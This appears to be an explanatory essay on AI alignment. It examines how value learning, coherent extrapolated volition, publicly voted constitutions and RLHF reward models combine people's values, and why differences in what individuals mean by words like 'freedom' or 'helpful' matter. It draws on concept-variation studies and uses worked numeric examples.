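# Interpreting what each person means when many people's values are combined into one target

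## How many people's values become one target, and where meaning enters

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want. A system that acts for many people needs a target, which can be a single goal, a ranking of outcomes or a utility function (which gives better outcomes higher numbers). People disagree about what the target should be, and one family of proposals tries to build it from the values of everyone the system will affect.

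The builder learns those values largely through words. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes a "constitution" that asks them to be honest, to act according to good values and to avoid harmful actions. Anthropic (2023) turned the votes of about 1,000 Americans into 75 principles for training a model. "Honest", "good" and "harmful" are value words, as are "freedom" and "fairness", because people use them to state what they care about. Two people can agree to the same sentence containing a value word but mean different things by it. A procedure that combines what people say therefore has to account for what each person means, or it will combine statements whose contents differ.

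### Learning, extrapolating and aggregating values

Value learning means inferring what people value from their statements, choices or other data. The alternative, writing the values into the system by hand, is notoriously difficult according to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026). Much of this literature follows a scheme by Liscio and colleagues, which *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in three steps. Value identification finds the values relevant to a society, value system estimation learns which of them each member puts first, and aggregation derives one value system to represent the whole society.

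Meaning has a definite place in this scheme. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, start from values as bare labels. A label acquires a meaning through its *grounding*, an ordering of the possible outcomes from least to most in line with that value. A person's value system then consists of weights on the labels, so that the worth of an outcome e to person j is

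V_j(e) = k_j1·G_1(e) + k_j2·G_2(e) + … + k_jm·G_m(e),

where G_i(e) measures how well e does by value i, and the weights k are positive and add up to one. The weights carry the person's index j. The groundings do not. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues grant that people may see the meaning of a value differently, but they assume that within one society and one domain a socially agreed grounding typically exists, because people who grow up in the same milieu absorb its values. They tested the method on data about train journeys, and there the assumption may do little harm: two travellers who want a fast train will rarely differ over which train is fast. With "freedom" it is a good deal bolder.

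What people say they want is often based on a mistake. Extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person would value with more knowledge, reflection and time. The Arbital article *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you think your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. Here you extrapolate to what someone would want with more knowledge. You can also extrapolate to what they would want after hearing more arguments. For example, someone set on revenge might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. A third way is to extrapolate to what someone would want if they knew themselves better, as when a person who wants green shoes outlawed discovers how much of that wish is bitterness towards the people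 who wear them.

An aggregation rule is a function that takes many people's values and returns one target. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) describes a family of such rules with a parameter p, which runs from a utilitarian rule at p = 1 to an egalitarian one at p = ∞. Each rule finds the compromise closest to everyone's value system, where "closest" means the smallest total distance at p = 1 and the smallest maximum distance at p = ∞. If three people give freedom weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the compromise is 0.1 at p = 1 and 0.5 at p = ∞. People have long disagreed about which is fairer, but neither number makes sense unless all three people were weighting the same thing. If the third person uses "freedom" to mean what the other two call "order", 0.5 is the midpoint between weights on two different values, so it isn't a meaningful weight for either.

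### Coherent extrapolated volition

The main proposal to extrapolate and combine the values of all humankind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for a superintelligent AI. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would honour his decision but go against his *volition*, Yudkowsky's term for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he asks for A.

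CEV does on a vast scale what a helpful friend would do for Fred. The AI would model each person's mind, perhaps from a complete readout of the brain, and work out what we would wish for if we had more knowledge, could think faster, were closer to being "the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer. It would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, the desires that converge would generate the AI's utility function, which is its target.

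Yudkowsky's one-sentence statement of CEV ends with "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". In his phrase-by-phrase explanation, he "arbitrarily" declares that the last phrase stands for the procedure's ability to revise, rewrite or replace itself. He regards CEV as an initial dynamic, a first procedure for finding out what procedure people would want to run. They might prefer another way of extrapolating, or no AI of this kind at all. The phrase therefore doesn't tell the AI to read our words the way we want it to, though readers concerned with meaning may take it that way, and it offers no theory of what anyone's words mean.

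Yudkowsky recognized that words alone make a bad target. He argues that programmers who gave an AI Ten Commandments or Four Great Moral Principles would leave out the psychology behind the commonsense interpretation of those statements, which make sense only to a mind that already shares human emotions. Arbital similarly warns that, for the word "right", a programmer must "put an actual computable question in there, not a word". It proposes a question specific to each person. A person's "right" at a given moment refers to the result of running the extrapolation on that person, so Fred's "right" and yours could in principle refer to different things. This is a theory of meaning of a sort, but it covers only "right" and "should".

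What people mean by value words matters to CEV because much of what Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate is verbal, including the arguments people have about morality. When a questioner suggests giving more say to the wise, he answers that a majority of extrapolated volitions would still have to decide how to judge "wisdom" and "kindness". That vote would settle little if the voters had different qualities in mind. A defender of CEV can reply that the AI doesn't need value words, since it works from minds and extrapolates what Fred would choose, whatever he would call it. This reply would work if extrapolation produced only choices among fully described futures, but it would also have to produce verbal judgments like these.

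Yudkowsky also imagines a man called Dennis, who "calls it fairness that he should own the world outright". He dismisses Dennis on grounds of impartiality, since nobody who had to leave their own name out of the advice would recommend listening to him. He doesn't discuss whether Dennis means what others mean by "fairness" and is wrong about it, or means something else. He expects extrapolation to reduce disagreements that come from different guesses about facts, poor reasoning, impulses that people would like to be weaker, and decisions that they would not want their volition to include, but he doesn't list differences of meaning. The omission is weak evidence of his views, because he called the essay obsolete in the essay itself and thought he might scrap the whole idea the following year.

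### What a word means, and in whose mouth

An idiolect is one person's own version of a language, including what that person means by each word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idiolects* (2004), most dictionaries define "livid" as "bluish" or "pale", but most English speakers lean towards red, because they know the phrase "livid with rage" and believe that rage reddens the face. So when a woman calls her neighbour's face livid, the word may mean "red" in her idiolect but "pale" in the dictionary. Philosophers and linguists dispute whether idiolects or shared languages come first. Noam Chomsky locates a language in the individual brain, and those who agree with him treat English as a loose name for many overlapping idiolects. David Lewis holds that a language belongs to a population whose members keep up a convention of speaking truthfully in it and trusting what they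 hear. Some who favour this social view deny that idiolects exist, and use the word only for a person's partial grasp of the common language.

The extension of an expression is whatever it actually picks out, and its intension is the rule that determines what it picks out in any possible situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* gives an example, supposing that Roger Federer is both the greatest tennis player of all time and the most famous Swiss citizen in 2020. The two descriptions then have the same extension, but their intensions differ because they might have picked out two different people if his career had gone a little differently. The idea of treating an intension as a function from situations to things goes back to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that, for him, the intension captures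 what we understand when we understand an expression, and finding the extension may take further empirical work. For a word like "free", the relevant situations are outcomes. The word's intension as Ana uses it covers every possible outcome, while a survey or a record of her choices shows how she applies it to a few.

Whether a sentence is true depends on the facts and on how people use its words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* gives the example of a sentence about Anand and chess, whose truth depends on Anand's relation to chess. The sentence would also be false if speakers used "chess" only for what we call tennis. Similarly, if one person says a new law made the country freer and another says it didn't, they may disagree about the law's effects or use "freer" differently.

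An ontology is the set of categories in which someone describes outcomes. Suppose one household puts all its recycling in one bin, while its neighbours sort glass, paper and metal into separate bins. Only the neighbours keep track of how much glass they recycle, and their wish for "more glass, never mind the paper" has no exact counterpart in the first household's categories. Categories also change as people learn. Arbital gives the example of someone who values heat and then learns that heat is not a basic ingredient of physics. It recommends that this person value disordered kinetic energy instead. Software agents that bargain on people's behalf can also have different ontologies, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe an architecture in which the agents align them to reach a common understanding of what an agreement is about.

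### Four people and the word "freedom"

A small example with four invented people shows the problem. Ana, Ben and Chen each say that freedom is what matters. By "freedom" Ana means non-interference, Ben means having real options, and Chen means collective self-rule, a community's power to govern itself. Dan says that order matters and freedom does not. An AI that acts for all four can bring about one of four outcomes, w1 to w4. The numbers show how much each outcome is worth to each person.

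| Person | What the person says | What they mean by "freedom" | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Freedom matters | Non-interference | 10 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Ben | Freedom matters | Having real options | 2 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Chen | Freedom matters | Collective self-rule | 2 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Dan | Order matters, freedom does not | Left open | 2 | 10 | 2 | 7 |

The numbers are on a common scale, so a 7 for Ana counts as much as a 7 for Chen. Many economists would reject that assumption, but it keeps the focus on meaning.

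Ana, Ben and Chen all agree with the same sentence, but each means something different by it and has a different favourite outcome. Ben and Dan contradict each other, yet their rows are identical. Dan's "order" may be close to what Ben calls "freedom", since people can count on their options only in a settled society. Or they may care about different things that happen to give the same ranking of these four outcomes but would lead them to rank a fifth differently. The table doesn't show which is true, because it records only how they rank the four outcomes, not the rule they would use to rank others.

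The model with one shared grounding works badly here. If Ana, Ben and Chen care only about freedom, each in their own sense, then each puts a weight of 1 on that label, and the formula gives all three the same ranking. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure a grounding's fit, or "coherence", by the share of people's pairwise comparisons that it reproduces. Four outcomes make six pairs per person, or eighteen in total, and no single ranking reproduces more than nine. The best shared meaning of "freedom" therefore scores 0.5, where 1 is a perfect fit. A builder can see from this score that something is wrong, but not whether people answered carelessly or meant different things. Splitting the label into three values, one for each sense, would make the fit perfect with no other change to the formula. But the learning starts from a list of labels, so somebody has to notice that this one needs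 splitting.

Whoever builds the target must also decide whose meaning counts. When Ana says "freedom", the AI could go by her own use of the word, the dictionary or her community's usage, and these can differ, as they do for "livid". If her own meaning counts, the evidence for it would have to come from what she does, what happens in her brain or how she answers questions. That evidence would also have to distinguish a difference in meaning from a difference in belief or value.

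Combining the four people's values could also make each person's values incoherent. Ana's high regard for w1 presumably fits her views on curfews and censorship, because they all rely on the same sense of "freedom". If a procedure combined Ana's sentence with Ben's sense of "freedom", it would attribute to her both the view that freedom is what matters and a preference for w1 over w2, even though w2 contains more freedom in Ben's sense.

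## How far people differ in what they mean by the same word

Ana, Ben, Chen and Dan are fictional, and real people might all mean much the same thing by "freedom". If they did, a builder could pool their statements without worrying about what each person meant. Psychologists have tested how much people differ in what they mean by the same word. The names of common animals are a natural place to start, because we would expect people to agree on these if they agree on any words.

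### Animals and politicians

For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Martí, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Half of them judged animals and half judged politicians. Each participant in the animal group received one target word, such as "finch", and chose which of two other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, was more similar to it. The nine animals other than the target made 36 pairs, and each pair came up twice. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, which rules out random clicking. Two different people gave the same answer only 50% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance.

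To find out how many versions of "finch" lay behind these answers, the researchers sorted the participants for each word into clusters whose members answered alike, apart from noise. Giving everyone a separate cluster would fit the answers perfectly and explain nothing, so the method starts with a preference for few clusters. Before it takes any answers into account, it gives a division into clusters of sizes x_1, …, x_k a probability proportional to

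(x_1 − 1)! · (x_2 − 1)! · … · (x_k − 1)!

With ten people, one big cluster scores 9! = 362,880, and a particular split into two groups of five scores 4! · 4! = 576. The method therefore ranks the split higher only if the answers favour it by a factor of more than 630. The researchers set the noise level so that two people in the same cluster would agree 88% of the time, the rate at which people agreed with themselves.

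Even with this preference for simplicity, the method found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. A sample of about 90 people per word will miss rare variants, so Martí and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. In its basic form it is

S = S_obs + ((n − 1)/n) · f_1² / (2 · f_2),

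where S_obs is the number of clusters found, n is the number of people, and f_1 and f_2 are the numbers of clusters with one member and with two. Many clusters with a single member suggest that many more remain unseen. If 100 people fall into ten clusters, four of them with one member and two with two, the estimate is about 14. A refined version of the formula gave roughly 5 to 50 variants per word in the population, which the researchers sum up as at least ten to thirty variants even for common nouns.

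How people are spread across the variants matters more than the number of variants. If 95% of people shared one concept of a penguin, a dozen rare alternatives would make little difference. Martí and colleagues therefore calculated the chance that two people picked at random belong to the same cluster. It ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians, so for most of these words, two people are more likely to have different concepts than the same one. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, Celeste Kidd, the study's senior author, put the figure for "penguin" at around 12%, slightly below the range in the paper.

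Two people with identical knowledge of penguins could answer a question about similarity differently because they compared the animals in different respects. A penguin resembles a chicken in its anatomy and a seal in its way of life. A second experiment used adjectives instead. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 others answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", with 105 adjectives for each of two animals or two politicians. The number of clusters was similar to that in the first experiment, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. The researchers also compared the counts word by word across the two experiments and report a cosine similarity of 0.92. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers that don't vary much, so the second experiment is better evidence for the rough number of variants than for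 which words have the most.

In their yes-or-no answers, nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful. They agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but split over whether he is interesting. Much of the disagreement is over judgments like these, and "graceful" and "interesting" could themselves mean different things to different people, as Martí and colleagues acknowledge. The psychologist Susan Gelman, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that people do share something, but that what they attach to a word may be more idiosyncratic than anyone had thought.

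Participants in the first experiment also guessed, on every trial, how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They tended to guess about two thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80%. Their guesses rose only on the questions with the highest agreement. People may guess two thirds when they have no idea, so the guess need not reflect a firm belief. Even so, someone who assumes that most people share their sense of a word has little reason to explain it, so researchers will seldom learn what survey respondents mean by a word unless they ask.

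### Abstract words

Value words are more abstract than "penguin", so people might differ over them more. Wang and Bi (2021) tested whether disagreement grows with abstractness in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*. They studied twenty adults and 90 Chinese nouns, which ranged from physical objects through social and emotional concepts to logical ones such as "relationship" and "effect" (Concepticon, *Concept list Wang 2021 90*). They used ratings to measure how each person related the words to one another, and recorded the pattern of brain activity that each word evoked. On both measures, people differed more over the more abstract words. Disagreement over a word depended on how much people experienced it through language and how much through the senses. This makes intuitive sense, since everyone can look at a chair but people learn "relationship" largely from what others say about it.

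A much larger set of brain scans suggests the opposite. Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, scanned three groups of 44, 44 and 23 people while they rated how familiar they were with a total of 806 nouns. For each noun, the researchers calculated how closely each person's pattern of brain activity matched other people's. The match was closer for abstract nouns in all three groups. In the default mode network, a set of connected brain regions, the correlation between a word's concreteness and the match across people was −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38. The effect remained after controlling for word frequency, length and the age at which people learn a word. Mazurchuk and colleagues suggest that abstract words draw on social and emotional experience, which people may share just as they share sight and touch.

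The new result has so far appeared only as a conference poster, but it makes Wang and Bi's imaging result look doubtful because it comes from 111 people, compared with their 20. It doesn't challenge their ratings, and it doesn't establish that people share the meanings of abstract words. If "justice" and "freedom" activate the same social and emotional regions in everybody, each word will produce a similar pattern across brains, even if people differ considerably in which outcomes they would call just or free, which is what someone interpreting their values needs to know.

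### Edge cases of freedom and justice

In an earlier experiment, three of the researchers who studied penguins asked people about the line directly (Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2019, *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*). They first had 130 people list the words most relevant to politics and took the ten most frequent, including "freedom", "equality", "fairness", "justice", "honesty" and "safety". They compared these with ten very common nouns and everyday words such as "friend", "day" and "adult". A new group of 104 people then sorted short descriptions under one of two opposites. For example, they decided whether making murder illegal is freedom or prohibition, whether taking wealth from the rich and giving it to the poor is equality or inequality, and whether stealing a thief's stolen property is justice or injustice.

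The researchers repeated each description later in slightly different words to check whether people answered consistently. They dropped eleven participants who answered inconsistently or gave the same guess about agreement every time. The rest answered both versions alike 86% of the time. The clustering method gave about five variants per word, or about seven without the preference for few clusters. People again overestimated how many others would agree with them, and their second most common guess was that 100 out of 100 would.

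The political words had no more variants than the common nouns, which seems to contradict Wang and Bi, but the study's design makes the comparison hard to interpret. Martí and colleagues deliberately chose borderline cases to split people as evenly as possible, so they asked about dusk for "day" and about a 17-year-old for "adult". A word tested only on borderline cases will look contested even if people agree about its other uses. The study therefore measures something near the maximum disagreement for each word, and it can't show how often people would disagree over ordinary cases of freedom or of daytime. The five variants found here also don't conflict with the larger numbers for animals, because the later study used twice as many people per word and a different sort of question.

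A combined target would still have to settle the edge cases. People don't need an AI to decide whether a prisoner in chains is free, but Ana and Ben would argue about whether a law that forbids something can make people freer.

### What people offer as examples of a value

Psychologists who study values have asked people for examples of them. In *Value Instantiations*, Hanel, Correa Vione and colleagues (2017) call a concrete example of an abstract value a *value instantiation*. Recycling, for instance, is an instantiation of protecting the environment. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) collected such examples from 630 people, most of them students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales. For four of 23 values from a standard list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, each participant described situations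 in which the value mattered, who was involved and what those people did.

Across all 23 values, only seven examples in Brazil, seven in Britain and none in India occurred to at least half of the people who had the value in question. More than half of the Brazilians thought of equal opportunities when they described equality. No example of freedom occurred to half of those who had it in any of the three countries. The Indian results should be treated with caution because many of the students wrote in a second language and the researchers struggled to interpret some of their answers.

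The differences between countries were smaller than one might guess. Only two examples differed by more than 50 percentage points: 62% of Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin as a way of protecting the environment, compared with 3% of Indians, and 57% of Britons mentioned art as an example of creativity, compared with 6% of Indians. Other examples reflected local circumstances, such as caste, which Indians mentioned under equality, and electric fences, which Brazilians mentioned under family security. Most of the variation was between people in the same country, so giving each country its own definitions of value words wouldn't solve the problem.

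Free recall is a poor test of meaning by itself, because people leave out what seems too obvious to mention. In a second study, Hanel and colleagues instead gave 427 Brazilian and 250 British students 138 examples (137 in Britain) and asked which of six values each example promoted most. They counted an example as correctly matched if students chose the value it came from more often than any other, by a statistically significant margin. The Brazilians matched 94 examples and the British 110, and 86 were matched in both countries. British students seldom thought of saving water as an example of protecting the environment, but they recognised it as one when they saw it.

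This is the best evidence in the literature that people share a good deal of what they mean by value words, though there are striking exceptions. Asked about "living your own life and not following the crowd", 83% of the British but only 1% of the Brazilians chose freedom. The Brazilians chose self-discipline, by 84% to 13%, although Schwartz's theory treats freedom and self-discipline as opposed. For travelling, 75% of the British chose freedom and 84% of the Brazilians chose pleasure. Some of these differences may come from translation between English and Portuguese. The task also allowed only one choice, so a student who picked pleasure for travelling may still have thought of travel as a kind of freedom. The wrong answers were random values such as wealth or obedience, so it was easy to find the right one without a precise idea of what it meant.

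People who agree on a word can also disagree about its most important applications. Hanel and colleagues cite survey evidence that people in Turkey value equality as much as people in other European countries but endorse equality between men and women less strongly. The two attitudes were slightly negatively correlated in Turkey but positively correlated in most other European countries. A system that inferred Turkish people's views on equality between men and women only from how much they value "equality" would misjudge many of them.

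The example a person thinks about can also affect how they act. *Applying the value of equality unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009) reports four experiments in which people thought about an instance of equality and then divided points between members of two arbitrary groups. Those who had thought about a typical instance divided the points more equally than those who had thought about an atypical one or had only been reminded of the value. For British participants, discrimination against left-handed people was atypical, though they found it highly unacceptable. The meaning of "equality" may shift a little within one person according to the example they last considered. Or the meaning may stay the same, and a familiar example may simply make people readier to act on it. Either way, a builder who infers what someone means by "equality" from one afternoon's behaviour may be measuring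 what that person had recently been thinking about.

Two recent machine learning studies bear on how much this variation matters. *Whose Values?* (2025) examines how people differ over which values a social media post expresses, and compares a single consensus model of their judgments with models fitted to each person. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) builds a shared list of value concepts from the phrases people use to explain their decisions, such as "protecting people's privacy". It assumes that the considerations people keep returning to are far fewer than the wordings they use for them. If so, people's values vary less than their language suggests, and some pairs of people will resemble Ben and Dan, who use opposing words but want the same outcomes. The paper also warns against grouping values too broadly, since a heading such as Schwartz's "self-direction" can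 cover creativity, autonomy, freedom of choice and privacy.

### Thirty conversations about "consciousness"

"Consciousness" is an especially important value word because many people think that being conscious determines who or what deserves moral concern. Between 2008 and 2018, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch asked dozens of people, mostly academics in cognitive science, AI and mathematics, what they meant by it. He asked whether they were conscious and how they could tell. When they answered with near-synonyms such as "awareness" or "experience", he pressed them to instead describe the structure of the process in enough detail that someone could, in principle, check for it in another mind. The conversations typically lasted one to three hours.

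Critch recalls about thirty of these conversations and sorts the answers into 17 kinds, none of which he heard from more than about three people. Some described consciousness as the mind's ability to examine its own thoughts. Others described a sense of purpose, the experience of pleasure and pain, the feeling of being awake, or an awareness of where their limbs were. One person described the sense of balance that a dizzy person loses. Nearly all of them valued what they had described. When Critch told people what others had answered, more than 80% seemed surprised. He concludes that people use the word for whichever inner process they value for its own sake, and that this looseness helps large alliances form around the word.

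He acknowledges that his method was informal. He took few notes, nobody else observed the conversations, and he reported the answers from memory years later. Some participants held several views of consciousness, and he kept talking with them until they settled on one main idea, which could have turned 30 overlapping accounts into 17 separate ones.

A critic raised a more basic objection, arguing that Critch may have produced the diversity he found by ruling out words like "awareness" and "experience", which are the most neutral way we have of pointing to consciousness. On this view, people share the idea that there is something it is like to be them. If they aren't allowed to say so, they can only guess at mechanisms, and their guesses will naturally differ. A second commenter compared this to asking people what matter consisted of before anyone had discovered atoms. They would have given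 different answers but still have been talking about the same stuff.

Critch replied that people might well have described the same structure, but he found that they didn't. He said their accounts were coherent and seemed to match processes that almost certainly occur in the brain. He preferred to take people at their word rather than suppose they had all failed to describe a single elusive thing. He conceded that his conclusion depends on consciousness being a process that runs on matter. The critic accepted that it may be such a process, but denied that this settles what the word refers to. He said that if his own consciousness turned out to run on a bunch of grapes, he would still have been talking about his experience all along.

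The critic's argument seems stronger. People can refer to a thing while holding mistaken views of how it works, so even if they coherently describe 17 real processes, they may be offering 17 theories of one thing. Evidence that people keep to their descriptions even when these have implications they would find hard to accept would support Critch. For example, he could ask the person who identified consciousness with a sense of where their limbs are whether a patient who has lost that sense but still sees, thinks and suffers is conscious. Someone who says yes was offering a theory and has just given it up, while someone who calmly says no probably does use the word in an unusual way. Critch doesn't report asking such questions, so his interviews leave both possibilities open.

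### Beliefs and associations that leave the meaning alone

The same doubt applies to the larger experiments, most clearly for politicians' names. People's answers about politicians fell into more clusters than their answers about animals, yet "Joe Biden" refers to the same man whoever says it. The clusters therefore can't reflect differences in whom the name refers to. They must reflect what people believe about Biden, how they feel about him, or what comes to mind when they hear his name. As Martí and colleagues point out, some theories of concepts count such things as part of the meaning. On those theories, a voter who learns something new about Biden comes to mean something slightly different by his name. That may be a useful way to think about the mind, but by that standard almost any difference in knowledge would be a difference in meaning, and a builder would have no way to say that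 two people disagree about the same man.

Kidd suggested that people disagree over whether penguins are heavy because they have never lifted one. Someone who has watched penguins waddle may think they are heavy, while someone who has read that birds have light skeletons may think they are light. Handing both people a penguin would settle the dispute without changing which birds either of them calls penguins.

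With value words, it is harder to tell whether people differ in their factual beliefs, their values, or what they mean by the word. Martí and colleagues asked in 2019 whether home schooling is education or ignorance. Two people who both mean "learning" by "education" could answer differently because one of them believes that children learn little at home. They also asked whether it is justice to execute a guilty man, and two people who both understand justice as giving everyone what they deserve could disagree about what a murderer deserves. Better information might end the first disagreement, and extrapolation is supposed to resolve disagreements of that kind. The second is a conflict of values, which an aggregation rule would have to settle by compromise. It is also possible that the two people mean different things by "justice". All three cases produce the same data, a pair of opposite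 answers, so telling them apart requires questions that hold the facts and the verdicts fixed.

Matching answers are no more reliable as a guide to what people mean. Ana and Ben would probably both classify "living your own life and not following the crowd" under freedom, as most of the British students did. But they would disagree about whether a man is free to travel if nobody stops him but he can't afford the fare. Ana, who means non-interference, would say he is, and Ben, who means real options, would say he isn't.

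## Pooling people's answers without interpreting them

Developers usually train AI systems on many people's views without asking those people questions like the one about the man who can't afford the fare. Some developers have people vote on sentences, which become principles for the system. More often, raters choose which of the system's outputs better fits a word such as "helpful", and the developer fits a single score to all their choices. Neither method records what anyone took the words to mean. The trained system still acts on some meaning, so it matters where that meaning came from.

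### Voting on sentences

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best documented case of voting, an Anthropic exercise with 1,002 Americans. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

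Polis also sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote, and here it found two. The researchers scored each statement s by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in the two groups:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B),

where GAC stands for "group-aware consensus". They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of rule by the majority, but it is stricter than that. Neither rate can exceed 1, so a statement needed at least 72% agreement in both groups, and one with 90% in one group and 80% in the other just missed.

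This rule protects a minority that rejects a sentence, but not one that accepts it in a different sense from everyone else. It probably favours sentences that each group can read in its own way, because spelling out one reading would lose the votes of people who hold another. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and concluded that participants tended to agree on how chatbots should behave, but the votes show only that participants agreed to sentences such as "AI should be respectful".

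Several people then edited the statements, for example by merging one about "thoughtful and truthful answers" with one about giving information "in an honest manner". They also turned each statement into an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They changed as little as possible to avoid adding their own views, but keeping the voters' words doesn't preserve what the voters meant by them. In training, the language model uses these instructions to compare pairs of responses, so the meaning of "respectful" it learned from other people's text determines which response it chooses.

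The public's constitution asked for responses that are "as unbiased and objective as possible", and Huang and colleagues attribute two of the trained model's behaviors to this emphasis on objectivity. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while a comparison model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. On political survey questions, however, it declined to give an opinion more often than the comparison model did. Both behaviors fit a sensible interpretation of "objective", but a voter could equally have wanted a chatbot that sets out every side of a political question, and nobody voted on which meaning to use. The researchers also left it to the model to settle conflicts between principles, a task they say will need much more human input.

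*Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the public can read and debate written principles, whereas the choices of paid raters are opaque. This advantage applies only to the wording of the principles, because someone has to test the model to find out what a word like "objective" has come to mean in practice.

### A designer's reading of "protect freedom"

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chen and Dan vote on the sentence "protect freedom". Everyone except Dan agrees, so it gets 75% support and would pass a 72% cut-off, even though it doesn't say which outcome to choose. More precise sentences would fail. Only Ana would vote for "leave people alone", and only Chen for "let communities govern themselves". "Give people real options" might get two votes, if Dan joined Ben.

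A designer now has to turn it into a target. The table shows what each reading of "freedom" would lead to, using the values from the original example.

| Reading of "freedom" | Target | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | w1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Having real options | w2 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 24 |
| Collective self-rule | w3 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
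| None of the three | w4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 28 |

If the designer reads "freedom" as non-interference, the target is w1, which is worth 16 in total. Ben and Chen, who voted for the principle, get 2 each, which is no more than Dan gets, although he voted against it. If the designer reads "freedom" as having real options, Dan gets his favourite outcome from a principle he opposed. No single reading leads to w4, the outcome with the highest total.

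The designer could instead combine people's meanings as well as their votes. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) discusses methods that do this. It treats a value as a function that scores actions from −1 to 1, and lets each person have a different function for the same value. In its example, two people both rank security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. The combined system will also rank security first, but its version of security may match neither person's. If one of them scores gun control at 1 and the other at −1, the average is 0, so the society's most important value gives no guidance on gun control.

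Averaging works better for "freedom" in the running example because w4 scores fairly high under all three senses, whereas no gun policy suits both people in the other case. Across the three senses, w1, w2 and w3 average 4.67 each and w4 averages 7, so w4 wins. Abia and colleagues therefore recommend combining personal interpretations only when they differ slightly. But a designer who has only the votes on "protect freedom" can't average the meanings or find out whether they are close.

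### One reward for many raters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people don't vote on principles. They look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, often under a heading such as "more helpful". The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The standard method assumes that a rater prefers response a to response b with probability

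P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

where r is the score. If two responses have equal scores, each wins half the time, and a larger gap makes the choice more predictable. There is only one r for all raters, so the method treats their disagreements as random noise around a shared standard.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what this method learns when raters don't share a standard. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was or what they were looking for. One of their examples is raters who interpret the labelling instructions differently. They proved that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a measure from voting that is, in effect, the share of comparisons a response wins, averaged over all the responses it could face.

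*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best-fitting scores rank responses by their average win rate. These scores make each response's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one, an identity the paper traces to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response that actually wins more must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to give every response any score, so real reward models will follow this ranking only roughly.

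An example shows how this affects meaning. A pupil asks a chatbot for help with a maths problem, and 100 raters judge which response is more helpful. Sixty think being helpful means giving the answer, and forty think it means teaching the method, so a response that gives the answer beats one that explains the method clearly by 60% to 40%. A third response is then added, which explains the method more clumsily, and all 100 raters like it less than the clear explanation.

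| Response | Against the answer | Against the clear explanation | Against the clumsy explanation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Clear explanation | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy explanation | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The clear explanation now has the highest score, though no rater has changed their mind and most still prefer the answer. The pooled sense of "helpful" has switched from the majority's to the minority's because the responses happened to include two versions of the explanation. Halpern and colleagues regard this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a particular risk with language models, which easily produce many paraphrases of the same response.

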